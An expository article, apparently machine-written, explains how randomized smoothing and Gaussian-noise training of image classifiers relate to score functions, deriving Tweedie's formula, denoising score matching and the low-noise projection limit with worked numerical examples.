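# Gaussian noise, randomized smoothing and denoising: how noise-robust classifiers relate to score functions

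## Scores, noisy data and robust classifiers: the background

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Training adjusts the network's weights, but one can also hold the weights fixed and compute how the probability of a chosen class would change if each pixel value changed slightly. This is the *input gradient*, the derivative of that probability with respect to the image. It has one number per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the probability fastest.

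Repeatedly changing a photograph of a dog in that direction, toward "truck", raises an ordinary classifier's probability of "truck" but only makes the photograph grainier. With a robust classifier, meaning one whose answers do not change easily under small disturbances of the image, the same procedure adds features of a truck. Nobody designed robust classifiers to do this, and the reason is still partly unknown. One promising explanation involves Gaussian noise, because a network that learns to remove such noise also learns which directions lead toward natural images.

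Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the input gradients of networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and a subset of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The gradients of ordinary networks had no pattern a person could make out, while those of robust networks traced edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this effect to generate images. They drew a random starting image from a Gaussian fitted to the target class, then followed the gradient of one robust network. The results were recognisable pictures, although the network labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

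The pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, on one measure and worse on another. Their Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images with confidence, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and her co-authors suspected that the Inception Score overstated the quality of their pictures, because using one classifier's gradient to raise its confidence in an image tends to raise other classifiers' confidence too.

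Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used the term *perceptually aligned gradients* for input gradients that, when followed, change an image into something a person recognises as the target class. Others also use the term for gradients that merely look sensible when displayed as images. Both uses rely mostly on visual judgement, and the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims of human alignment in robust vision models rested largely on looking at pictures.

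### Adversarial examples and training against them

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier now gives a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence against such images into a single formula. Let x be an image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, the error measure that training reduces. Let S be the set of perturbations δ that an attacker may add. *Adversarial training* looks for the weights that solve

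min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted change that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack found. In practice the trainer approximates the attack by taking a few steps along the input gradient of the loss, pulling the image back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it, and then updates the weights on the altered image. S may limit the change to any single pixel, as it did in Mądry's experiments, or the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the summed squared changes.

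The method was partly successful, and the network of Mądry and his co-authors kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs in ten classes). Later work has improved on that figure, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge neural networks far less robust than human vision.

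*Gaussian augmentation* is the cheaper relative. The trainer adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of each training image and leaves the label alone. The standard deviation of that noise, with pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the *noise level* σ. The objective becomes

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + ε, y) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where N(0, σ²I) is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same spread σ in every pixel. An average over random noise has replaced the maximum over chosen perturbations, and no attack takes place during training. It is far from obvious that the two should shape a network's gradients in the same way.

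### Smoothed classifiers and the size of the noise

Noise can also enter when the classifier makes its prediction. Take any base classifier f, feed it many noisy copies of one image and average the outputs:

f̂_σ(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The result is a *smoothed classifier*, and building one is called randomized smoothing. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, each noisy copy casts a vote for one class and the class with the most votes wins. The attraction is a guarantee. Suppose the winning class A gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up B a share p_B. Then no perturbation shorter than

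R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. R is the *certified radius*. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ runs it backwards, from a share to a point: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is therefore 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

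The number 0.64 is the clean image's distance from a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the correct side of such a boundary, the clean image must sit 1.28 standard deviations away from it, and 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Cohen and his co-authors proved that the flat boundary is the worst case, so a curved or ragged one is at least as safe. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two vote shares alone. Earlier guarantees of the same kind had smaller radii.

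Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so researchers estimate them by sampling. Cohen and his co-authors used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of photographs correctly, and for 49% it did so with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of photographs had a correct label with a certified radius of at least 3. At a fixed noise level, the certified radius depends on how consistently the base classifier labels the noisy copies. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) averaged 3 to 10 similar networks to make a base classifier whose output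 varies less between noisy copies. This increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best single network in the group.

A radius of 0.64, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour photograph, changes each pixel value by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The noise used to obtain the certificate is much larger. The photograph has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, and the noise in each adds σ² on average to the squared length, so the squared length is about dσ² and the length is about σ√d. At σ = 0.5 the length is about 194, and almost every draw falls within 1 or 2 of that figure.

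Along any one direction chosen in advance, however, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. The noise is long only because it has a small component in each of 150,528 perpendicular directions. This is why certified radii are of the order of σ rather than σ√d. An adversarial shift of 0.64 is about a three-hundredth of the length of the noise, but it is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise along the direction of the shift. If the decision boundary is flat, that is enough to reduce a 90% majority to an even split.

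The length of the noise also explains why the base classifier needs special training. A high-dimensional Gaussian centred on a photograph puts almost none of its mass near the photograph, so noisy images and natural images barely overlap. There is no reason to expect a network trained only on clean photographs to classify noisy ones well. Cohen and his co-authors therefore trained theirs with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ they used for smoothing. Kaur and her co-authors then found that the gradients of such a smoothed ImageNet network are perceptually aligned, even though it was trained without adversarial examples.

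### Noisy densities, scores and data that fill no volume

A probability density p(x) gives the probability per unit of volume around each possible image x. If p is the density of clean images, adding Gaussian noise to them produces the *noisy density*

p_σ(x) = ∫ p(z) N(x; z, σ²I) dz.

This integral is a convolution. It adds up Gaussians of width σ centered on every clean image z, each weighted by p(z), so p_σ is a blurred copy of p. The *score* is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image, ∇ log p_σ(x). It points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. Restricting the clean images to one class y gives the class-conditional score, ∇ log p_σ(x|y).

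A simple example is a set of one-pixel pictures, half of them black (0) and half white (1). The clean density consists of two spikes. Noise of level 0.2 widens the spikes into two humps with a dip at mid-grey, where the score is zero. At 0.7 the score is about +7 and points toward white, and at 0.3 it is about −7 and points toward black. At 1.2, past white, it is −5 and points back toward white. At noise level 1, the humps merge into one centred on mid-grey, and the score at 1 is about −0.4, which points away from a perfectly clean white picture toward grey. The score therefore depends on the noise level, pointing toward black or white when the noise is low and toward their average when it is high.

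Without noise, the example has no score, because the density between the spikes is zero and the logarithm of zero does not exist. Photographs have the same problem in many dimensions. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on or near a *data manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values, much as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The sheet has no volume, so probability per unit of volume is undefined on it and zero everywhere else.

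Salvatore and his co-authors estimated how many dimensions the surface containing a class's real images has. One estimate, based on how many directions carry most of the variation, gave about 10 dimensions for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, out of 3,072 pixel values. Another, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20. For 224×224 photographs, the two estimates were about 20 and 45, out of 150,528. The neighbour-based figures are lower bounds, so the true surfaces may have more dimensions, but still far fewer than the number of pixel values. By the first method, the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence spread across about 3,060 dimensions. Following an input gradient can therefore raise a class's probability without bringing the image anywhere near a real picture of that class.

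Adding Gaussian noise to data gives them a density that is positive everywhere, so the score is defined at every point. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) trained a network to estimate the score of CIFAR-10 photographs. On clean images, the training loss first fell and then fluctuated irregularly. With noise of level 0.01, which the eye can barely detect, the loss converged. Song and Ermon also used stronger noise to scatter training examples into the regions between clusters of images, where data are scarce and estimated scores are therefore unreliable.

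Noise fixes a similar problem for classifiers. The best possible classifier would compute the probability of each class from the class densities, but *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that those densities are zero or undefined away from the data manifold. Robustness depends largely on how a classifier behaves there. Once noise has blurred each class, the best classifier has a definite output and gradient for every possible image.

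A *diffusion model* is a generative model built from denoisers for many noise levels. Tweedie's formula converts each denoiser into the score at its noise level. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level step by step until the image is clean.

Srinivas and his co-authors took their scores from such a model and compared them with the input gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers that they had made robust in several ways, including randomized smoothing and adversarial training. They measured visual similarity using another network's internal responses. As robustness increased, the gradients looked more like the score, up to a peak; beyond that, the resemblance faded and accuracy dropped. The score stood in for the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody can compute for photographs, so the result shows that the two kinds of gradient are similar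 but leaves open how exact the relation is.

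## Tweedie's formula: a denoiser gives the score

A diffusion model has no explicit density inside it, only denoisers. Srinivas and his co-authors could nevertheless take scores from one, because a short formula connects the two. Let x₀ be a clean image and x = x₀ + ε a noisy copy of it, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I). The ideal *denoiser* D_σ returns the average clean image given x: the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x, with more weight on the more probable ones. *Tweedie's formula* states that

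D_σ(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x).

The score multiplied by σ² is therefore the change that the ideal denoiser makes to the noisy image. Statisticians knew this formula decades before anyone trained a neural network to remove noise. They used it in the other direction, first estimating the density and then computing the denoised value from it.

### Estimation without a prior

Herbert Robbins's 1956 paper *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* considers a statistician who faces the same estimation problem many times. Each time, an unknown quantity λ is drawn from some distribution, the *prior*, and the statistician sees only an observation x whose probability depends on λ in a known way. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of λ given x, called the posterior mean. (The expected squared error is the variance of λ given x, which the guess doesn't affect, plus the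 squared distance between the guess and that mean.) Computing the posterior mean directly requires the prior, which nobody knows in practice. Robbins proposed using the accumulated observations in place of the prior, an approach he called *empirical Bayes*.

His first case was counts. Suppose each driver has a personal accident rate λ, and the driver's number of claims in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. For a driver with x claims, the posterior mean of λ is

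(x + 1) · p(x + 1) / p(x),

where p(x) is the share of all drivers who made exactly x claims. This works because λ times the Poisson probability of x claims equals x + 1 times the Poisson probability of x + 1 claims, so an average over unknown rates turns into a ratio of observable frequencies. In one year of records from a European car insurer, 7,840 of 9,461 policyholders made no claim and 1,317 made one. The estimated rate for a driver with no claims is 1,317/7,840, or about 0.17 claims a year. The driver's own record alone would suggest zero.

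Robbins's last example covered every case in which the probability of x given λ has the form e^{λx} f(x) h(λ). In these cases, the posterior mean of λ is the derivative of log(p(x)/f(x)), where p is the distribution of the observations. Robbins thanked Maurice Tweedie, a British statistician, for this example and cited a 1947 paper of his. Robbins did not write out the Gaussian case, but it follows directly. A Gaussian density with mean λ and variance 1 is the product of e^{λx}, e^{−x²/2} and a factor that depends only on λ, so f(x) = e^{−x²/2}. The derivative of −log f(x) is therefore x, and the posterior mean is x plus the derivative of log p(x). This is Tweedie's formula for one pixel and σ = 1.

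Koichi Miyasawa published the Gaussian result independently in 1961, so *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) uses the name "Tweedie-Miyasawa theory". Dyson had introduced the same correction in 1926, before either Tweedie or Miyasawa.

Bradley Efron did much to make the formula well known by applying it to selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If a researcher measures thousands of quantities with some error and picks out the largest results, those results are probably too large, because upward errors helped put them at the top. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how to correct for it by estimating the density of all the standardised results and adding the slope of the log-density at each result to that result. In the upper tail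 the density is falling, so the slope is negative and the largest results shrink. The correction requires no assumption about how the true genetic effects are distributed.

Genetic results suit this method because each is a single number and there are very many of them. A photograph has so many pixel values that no collection of photographs could fill the intervals. But image researchers have clean examples, which Robbins's statistician usually lacked, so they can add the noise themselves and train a network to remove it. The formula then gives them the score of a density they could not have estimated by counting.

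### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from the noisy density,

p_σ(x) = ∫ p(x₀) N(x; x₀, σ²I) dx₀.

On the right-hand side, x appears only in the Gaussian. The gradient of a Gaussian is the same Gaussian times a simple factor:

∇ N(x; x₀, σ²I) = ((x₀ − x)/σ²) N(x; x₀, σ²I).

Taking the gradient inside the integral gives

∇p_σ(x) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x₀ − x) p(x₀) N(x; x₀, σ²I) dx₀.

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x). The left side becomes ∇ log p_σ(x), because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the function divided by the function. On the right, Bayes' rule says that p(x₀) N(x; x₀, σ²I) / p_σ(x) is the posterior density p(x₀|x), the density of the clean image given the noisy one. Hence

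∇ log p_σ(x) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x₀ − x) p(x₀|x) dx₀ = (D_σ(x) − x)/σ².

Multiplying by σ² and adding x gives Tweedie's formula. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) contains the same derivation for medical images.

The derivation never differentiates p, so only the Gaussian needs to be smooth. The formula still holds if the clean images lie on a surface with zero volume or consist of a few isolated points. In those cases, an average over the clean images replaces the integral.

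The formula also relates the score to the noise. Since x − x₀ is the noise, x − D_σ(x) is the average noise given x, taken over every clean image x₀ that could have produced x. The score is minus that average divided by σ², so it points in the opposite direction to the average noise.

Classifiers call for a version with labels. *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation* (2024) carries an additional variable through every line of the derivation. The steps stay valid as long as the noise does not depend on that variable once the clean image is fixed. With a class label y as the variable, the result is

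D_σ(x, y) = x + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x|y),

where D_σ(x, y) is the average clean image of class y given x.

Many diffusion models also shrink the image while adding noise, so that x = αx₀ + βn, where α is below 1 and n is noise with standard deviation 1. *DUO* (2026) derives the denoiser for this case as (x + β² times the score)/α. Setting α = 1 and β = σ gives the formula above.

### An example with two clean values

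Suppose that clean data take only the values +1 and −1, with equal probability, and that the noise level is 0.5. Someone observes x = 0.2. The clean value was more likely +1, which is 0.8 away, than −1, which is 1.2 away. The Gaussian densities at these distances are proportional to e^{−1.28} and e^{−2.88}, so the odds are e^{1.6} to 1, or about 83% to 17%. The ideal denoiser returns the average,

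D = 0.832 × (+1) + 0.168 × (−1) = 0.664,

which is tanh(0.8). Tweedie's formula then gives a score of (0.664 − 0.2)/0.25, or about 1.86.

The noisy density confirms this. It is about 3.8% higher at x = 0.21 than at x = 0.19, so its logarithm rises by about 0.0371 over a distance of 0.02, a rate of 1.86. Strasman (2026), in *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models*, gives the score for two clean values at +a and −a and any noise level:

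−x/σ² + (a/σ²) tanh(ax/σ²).

With a = 1, σ = 0.5 and x = 0.2 this is −0.8 + 4 × 0.664, again 1.86.

The denoiser returned 0.664, a value that never occurs in the clean data. It minimises squared error by returning the average of the possible clean values, and when the clean value is uncertain, this average lies between them. The same averaging makes denoised photographs blurry. The table below gives more values at the same noise level.

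| Noisy value x | Probability that the clean value was +1 | Denoiser's output | Score | Slope of the denoiser | Variance of the clean value given x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 1.86 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.86 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | −0.003 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | −2.00 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

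The score happens to be almost the same at 0.2 and 0.5, and the denoiser moves the value by 0.46 at both points. But the clean value is quite uncertain at 0.2 and nearly certain at 0.5. This difference shows up in the slope of the denoiser but not in the score alone.

### What the denoiser's Jacobian measures

In the table, the variance of the clean value is always σ² = 0.25 times the slope of the denoiser. The same relation holds for images. The slope becomes the *Jacobian* ∇D_σ(x), a square matrix whose entries give the rate at which each denoised pixel changes with each noisy pixel. The variance becomes the covariance matrix of the clean image given the noisy one.

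To derive the relation, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule:

log p(x₀|x) = log N(x; x₀, σ²I) + log p(x₀) − log p_σ(x).

The gradient of the first term with respect to x is (x₀ − x)/σ². The second term does not contain x. The gradient of log p_σ(x) is (D_σ(x) − x)/σ², by Tweedie's formula. After subtraction x cancels, which leaves

∇ log p(x₀|x) = (x₀ − D_σ(x))/σ².

The denoiser is the average of x₀ under p(x₀|x), so differentiating it means differentiating p(x₀|x), which equals p(x₀|x) times the gradient just found:

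∇D_σ(x) = (1/σ²) E[ x₀ (x₀ − D_σ(x))ᵀ | x ].

Given x, the difference x₀ − D_σ(x) averages to zero. One can therefore subtract D_σ(x) from the first x₀ as well without changing the result, and the expression becomes the covariance of x₀. So

Cov[x₀|x] = σ² ∇D_σ(x).

*Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) traces this second-order formula to a 1971 paper by Hatsell and Nolte. *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) extends the pattern to higher moments, which depend on higher derivatives of the log-density.

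The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser thus measures how uncertain the clean image remains in each direction. If a small change to the noisy image in one direction leaves the denoised image unchanged, the clean image has no remaining uncertainty in that direction. If the denoised image changes by the same amount, the variance of the clean image in that direction is σ², the same as the noise variance. In the two-value example, the slope at x = 0 is 4 because a small change in x shifts the balance between two widely separated candidates. Adding up the variances over all pixels gives the denoiser's expected squared error at x, so we can estimate an ideal denoiser's error without access to the clean image.

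A covariance matrix is symmetric, and no direction can have negative variance. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) concludes from this that an ideal denoiser's Jacobian must be symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line.) The Jacobian is symmetric because the ideal denoiser is the gradient of a single function, ½‖x‖² + σ² log p_σ(x). An ordinary neural network need not be the gradient of any function. If its Jacobian is clearly asymmetric or has a negative eigenvalue, the network cannot be the ideal denoiser for any data, and dividing its correction by σ² gives a vector field that is not exactly a score.

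For a 224×224 photograph, the covariance matrix has about 23 billion entries, too many to write out. *Improved denoising diffusion probabilistic models with efficient non-diagonal covariance modeling* (2026) describes two ways to obtain the covariance. The first is to differentiate the score, as above, and the second is to train a model of the covariance directly on pairs of clean and noisy images, again with a squared error.

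### Learning the score by regression

So far we have assumed that we already have the ideal denoiser. We still need to show that ordinary training leads towards it, a step that machine learning researchers reached by a different route from the statisticians.

Suppose one wants a network s(x) that approximates the score of some density p. The natural loss is

½ E‖ s(x) − ∇ log p(x) ‖²,

but the trainer does not know ∇ log p(x). In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen showed how to remove it, a method called *score matching*. Expanding the square gives ½E‖s(x)‖², a constant that does not depend on s, and a cross term, −E[s(x)·∇ log p(x)]. Since p times ∇ log p is ∇p, the cross term equals −∫ s(x)·∇p(x) dx. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to s, provided that p times s vanishes far from the data, and the loss becomes

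E[ ½‖s(x)‖² + div s(x) ] + constant.

Here div s, the divergence, is the sum over all pixels of the rate at which each component of s changes with its own pixel. The objective no longer contains the unknown score, so the trainer can estimate it from data. Strasman points out that the proof depends on the squared loss. Expanding the square gives a cross term that is linear in the unknown score, so integration by parts can remove that score. With other powers of the error, the unknown score appears nonlinearly, and in general no comparable trick exists.

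Computing the divergence for photographs takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate derivative for every pixel value. Clean photographs may also have no score for the method to learn, for the reasons that led Song and Ermon to add noise.

Pascal Vincent's *denoising score matching* (2011) avoids both. The trainer takes a clean image x₀, adds noise to obtain x, and fits the network to the target

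T = (x₀ − x)/σ²

by minimising E‖s(x) − T‖². The target is the gradient of the log of the Gaussian centred on x₀, and the trainer knows it exactly, having just drawn the noise. At first sight this is the wrong target. It points to the particular clean image that this training example started from, while the score depends on all the clean images that could have produced x.

The squared loss closes the gap. Fix x and let m(x) be the average of T over the clean images that could have produced it. Write s(x) − T as (s(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − T) and expand the square. The cross term is twice the product of s(x) − m(x), which is fixed once x is, and m(x) − T, which averages to zero. Therefore

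E[ ‖s(x) − T‖² | x ] = ‖s(x) − m(x)‖² + E[ ‖m(x) − T‖² | x ].

The network affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when s(x) = m(x). Here m(x) is the average of (x₀ − x)/σ² given x, which equals (D_σ(x) − x)/σ². By Tweedie's formula, this is the score. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data will therefore learn ∇ log p_σ(x), even though no training example contains it.

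In the two-value example, the training pairs with x = 0.2 have only two possible targets: 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 if the clean value was +1, and −1.2/0.25 = −4.8 if it was −1. Weighted by their probabilities, 83% and 17%, the targets average to 1.86, which is the true score. If training minimised the absolute error instead, the best prediction would be the median target, 3.2, and the matching denoiser would return exactly +1 despite the 17% chance that the clean value was −1. Such a loss gives sharper output, but Tweedie's formula does not apply to the resulting denoiser.

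Substituting s(x) = (D(x) − x)/σ² into Vincent's loss turns it into

(1/σ⁴) E‖ D(x) − x₀ ‖².

The denoising score matching loss is, up to a constant factor, the mean squared error of a denoiser. Anyone who trains a network to remove Gaussian noise with a squared loss is therefore doing score matching, even if they didn't set out to model a density.

Even a perfect network has a positive loss, because the targets scatter around their average. At x = 0.2 in the example, this scatter contributes 8.9 to the loss. Nobody knows the minimum loss for photographs, so the loss alone does not show how accurate a learned score is. But when two networks are evaluated on the same data at the same noise level, the one with the lower expected loss has the smaller average squared error in its score.

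### Other kinds of noise

Vincent's argument extends to other kinds of noise better than Tweedie's formula does. Strasman proves that for any smooth noise, the score of the noisy density is the average, given x, of the gradient of log q(x|x₀), where q(x|x₀) is the density of the noisy image x given the clean image x₀. A network can learn this average by regression, as before. Gaussian noise is special because the gradient is linear in x₀, so its average depends only on the average clean image, which is the denoiser's output. With logistic noise of scale s, which has heavier tails, the gradient is tanh((x₀ − x)/2s)/s for each pixel. The average clean image does not determine the average of this gradient, so even a very good denoiser for such noise may not give the score.

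Researchers have worked out replacements for particular cases. *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data* (Du and Hu, 2019) starts from Tweedie's formula to handle observations that follow a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian values.

Tweedie's formula needs only a small change when the Gaussian noise is correlated between pixels. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes D(x) = x + Σ∇ log p(x), where p is now the density of the data with this noise added. In *Generalized Score Matching*, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) studied two different distributions blurred by the same correlated noise. As the noise grows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, falls. They proved that the rate of this fall is half the average squared difference between the two scores, written as a matrix to cover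 every pair of directions. Earlier work had proved this for noise of equal strength in every direction. If one distribution is the data and the other a model, the squared error in the scores therefore measures how fast noise erases the difference between them. This is a reason to use the squared loss besides its convenience in the proofs.

### Limits of the formula in practice

Tweedie's formula holds exactly for the ideal denoiser, which a trained network only approximates. Computing the score divides any error in the network's output by σ², which multiplies the error by 4 at σ = 0.5 and by 10,000 at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in one pixel of the denoised image, about a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, becomes an error of 10 in the score.

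When training uses unlimited noise samples but a fixed set of photographs, the exact minimiser of the loss is the ideal denoiser for those photographs alone. It always outputs a weighted average of them, and its score is the score of the blurred training set. A network that approximates the score of photographs in general does so because it has not minimised its training loss perfectly, and Tweedie's formula gives no guarantee about what it has learned instead.

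Converting a denoiser's output into a score also requires the correct noise level. If a denoiser trained at σ = 0.5 maps 0.2 to 0.664, the score is 1.86, but using σ = 0.25 in the conversion gives 7.4. When training images have different noise levels and the network isn't given the level of each image, its output mixes the clean images that are plausible at each level, and no single factor σ² converts the correction into a score. Diffusion models usually avoid this by giving the network the noise level as a second input.

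Even a perfect denoiser gives the score of the blurred data. When σ is very small, the blurred density is close to the clean one. Strasman shows that the distance between the two, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, is at most σ√d, the typical length of the noise. But a small σ also makes the regression harder, because the average squared length of the target is d/σ². For a 224×224 photograph, the target's typical length is about 780 at σ = 0.5 and about 39,000 at σ = 0.01.

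Large targets are a problem because the score may not grow as fast as they do. Suppose a single clean pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The score of the noisy density then has a typical size of about 1 however small the noise is, but at σ = 0.01 the individual targets scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 100. Averaging 10,000 targets at nearly the same x would still leave an error about as large as the score. Real networks share information between neighbouring values of x, which helps, but the score is still small compared with the scatter in the targets.

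When data lie in separate clusters, the score is hard to learn between them. In the two-value example at σ = 0.5, the noisy density is 3.7 times higher at +1 than at the midpoint, and the score at the midpoint changes at a rate of 12 per unit of x. At σ = 0.1, the density is more than 10²¹ times higher at +1, and the rate is 9,900. Almost no training examples fall near the midpoint at this noise level, so a network can have a nearly perfect loss even if its score between the clusters is arbitrary. Stronger noise, as in Song and Ermon's training, puts more examples in the gap but also blurs the data more, so no single noise level both fills the gap and preserves detail.

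## Denoising at low noise as projection onto the data

When noise is strong, many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the ideal denoiser averages over all of them. As the noise level falls, fewer candidates remain plausible. If the clean images lie on a smooth surface, the average approaches the point on that surface nearest to the noisy image, called the image's *projection* onto the surface. At low noise, the score therefore shows where the data are but contains little information about which images are common.

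### Why the average tends to the nearest point

Suppose the clean images lie on a surface M with k dimensions, inside the d-dimensional space of pixel values, and let p(z) be their probability per unit of area on M. The noisy density is

p_σ(x) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) ∫_M p(z) exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)) dz.

The ideal denoiser averages the clean images z, with weights proportional to p(z) exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)). If two equally common images are at distances 0.3 and 0.4 from x, the nearer one has 1.15 times the weight of the other at σ = 0.5, 33 times at σ = 0.1, and more than a million times at σ = 0.05.

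Laplace's method gives the limit of D_σ(x) as σ goes to 0. Let π(x) be the nearest point of M to x, and dist(x) the distance between them. At low noise, only a small patch of M around π(x) contributes noticeably to the integral. Let u be the displacement along the surface from π(x) to a point on this patch. The point's squared distance from x is smallest at u = 0, so near there it is approximately dist(x)² + uᵀHu, where the matrix H depends on how the surface curves. The density p hardly changes over the patch, so we can treat it as constant. The weights then form a bell curve in u, centred on zero with width of order σ. As σ goes to 0, the curve narrows to a point, so D_σ(x) tends to π(x).

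The same approximation gives the noisy density itself:

−σ² log p_σ(x) ≈ ½ dist(x)² + ½(d − k) σ² log(2πσ²) + terms of order σ².

Everything after the first term vanishes as σ goes to 0, which leaves half the squared distance to the surface. The gradient of ½ dist(x)² is x − π(x). (When x moves slightly, π(x) moves too, but it moves along the surface, at right angles to the line from x, and this doesn't change the distance to first order.) By Tweedie's formula, σ² times the score is D_σ(x) − x, so

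σ² ∇ log p_σ(x) → π(x) − x = −∇ ½ dist(x)².

The density p(z) no longer appears because it affects the score only through a term that stays bounded as the noise falls, while the part of the score that points to the surface grows like dist(x)/σ².

The limit requires a unique nearest point. The *reach* of a surface is the largest distance within which every point has exactly one nearest point on the surface. In *Landing with the Score*, Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved the limit for smooth, closed surfaces of finite size with a smooth density on them. Within any tube around the surface that is narrower than the reach, the denoiser's output differs from the nearest point by at most a constant times σ|log σ|³. The constant depends on the surface, the density and the width of the tube, so the theorem doesn't establish how low the noise must be for photographs.

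### Data on a circle

For a circle, one can compute the ideal denoiser at every noise level. Let the data be uniform on a circle of radius 1, and let x lie at distance r from the centre. A point on the circle at angle φ from the direction of x has squared distance r² + 1 − 2r cos φ, so its weight is proportional to exp(κ cos φ), with κ = r/σ². By symmetry the average lies on the line from the centre through x. Its distance from the centre is the weighted average of cos φ, which is

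I₁(r/σ²) / I₀(r/σ²).

I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. I₀(κ) is the average of exp(κ cos φ) over all angles φ, and I₁(κ) is the average of cos φ · exp(κ cos φ). When κ is large, I₁(κ)/I₀(κ) is about 1 − 1/(2κ), or 1 − σ²/(2r).

At r = 1.3 and σ = 0.1, the denoiser returns a point at radius 0.996, almost on the circle. At σ = 0.5, it returns a point at radius 0.90. The plausible clean points spread about 26 degrees to either side at σ = 0.5, compared with 5 degrees at σ = 0.1, so their average lies further inside the circle.

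The centre of the circle is equally far from every data point. The denoiser returns the centre at every noise level, so the projection limit fails there. Near the centre, the nearest data point is unique, but the denoiser's output approaches it only when the noise is much lower. The table shows this and gives the eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian for changes of x along and across the circle.

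| Radius of x | σ | Radius of the denoiser's output | Eigenvalue along the circle | Eigenvalue across it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 17.9 | 2.3 |

### Sensitive along the surface, flat across it

If x lies on the circle and moves slightly along it, the nearest point moves with it, so the eigenvalue is close to 1. If x moves straight outwards, the nearest point doesn't move, so the eigenvalue is close to 0. The value 0.77 at radius 1.3 comes from the circle's curvature, because a small sideways step there moves the nearest point only 1/1.3 as far.

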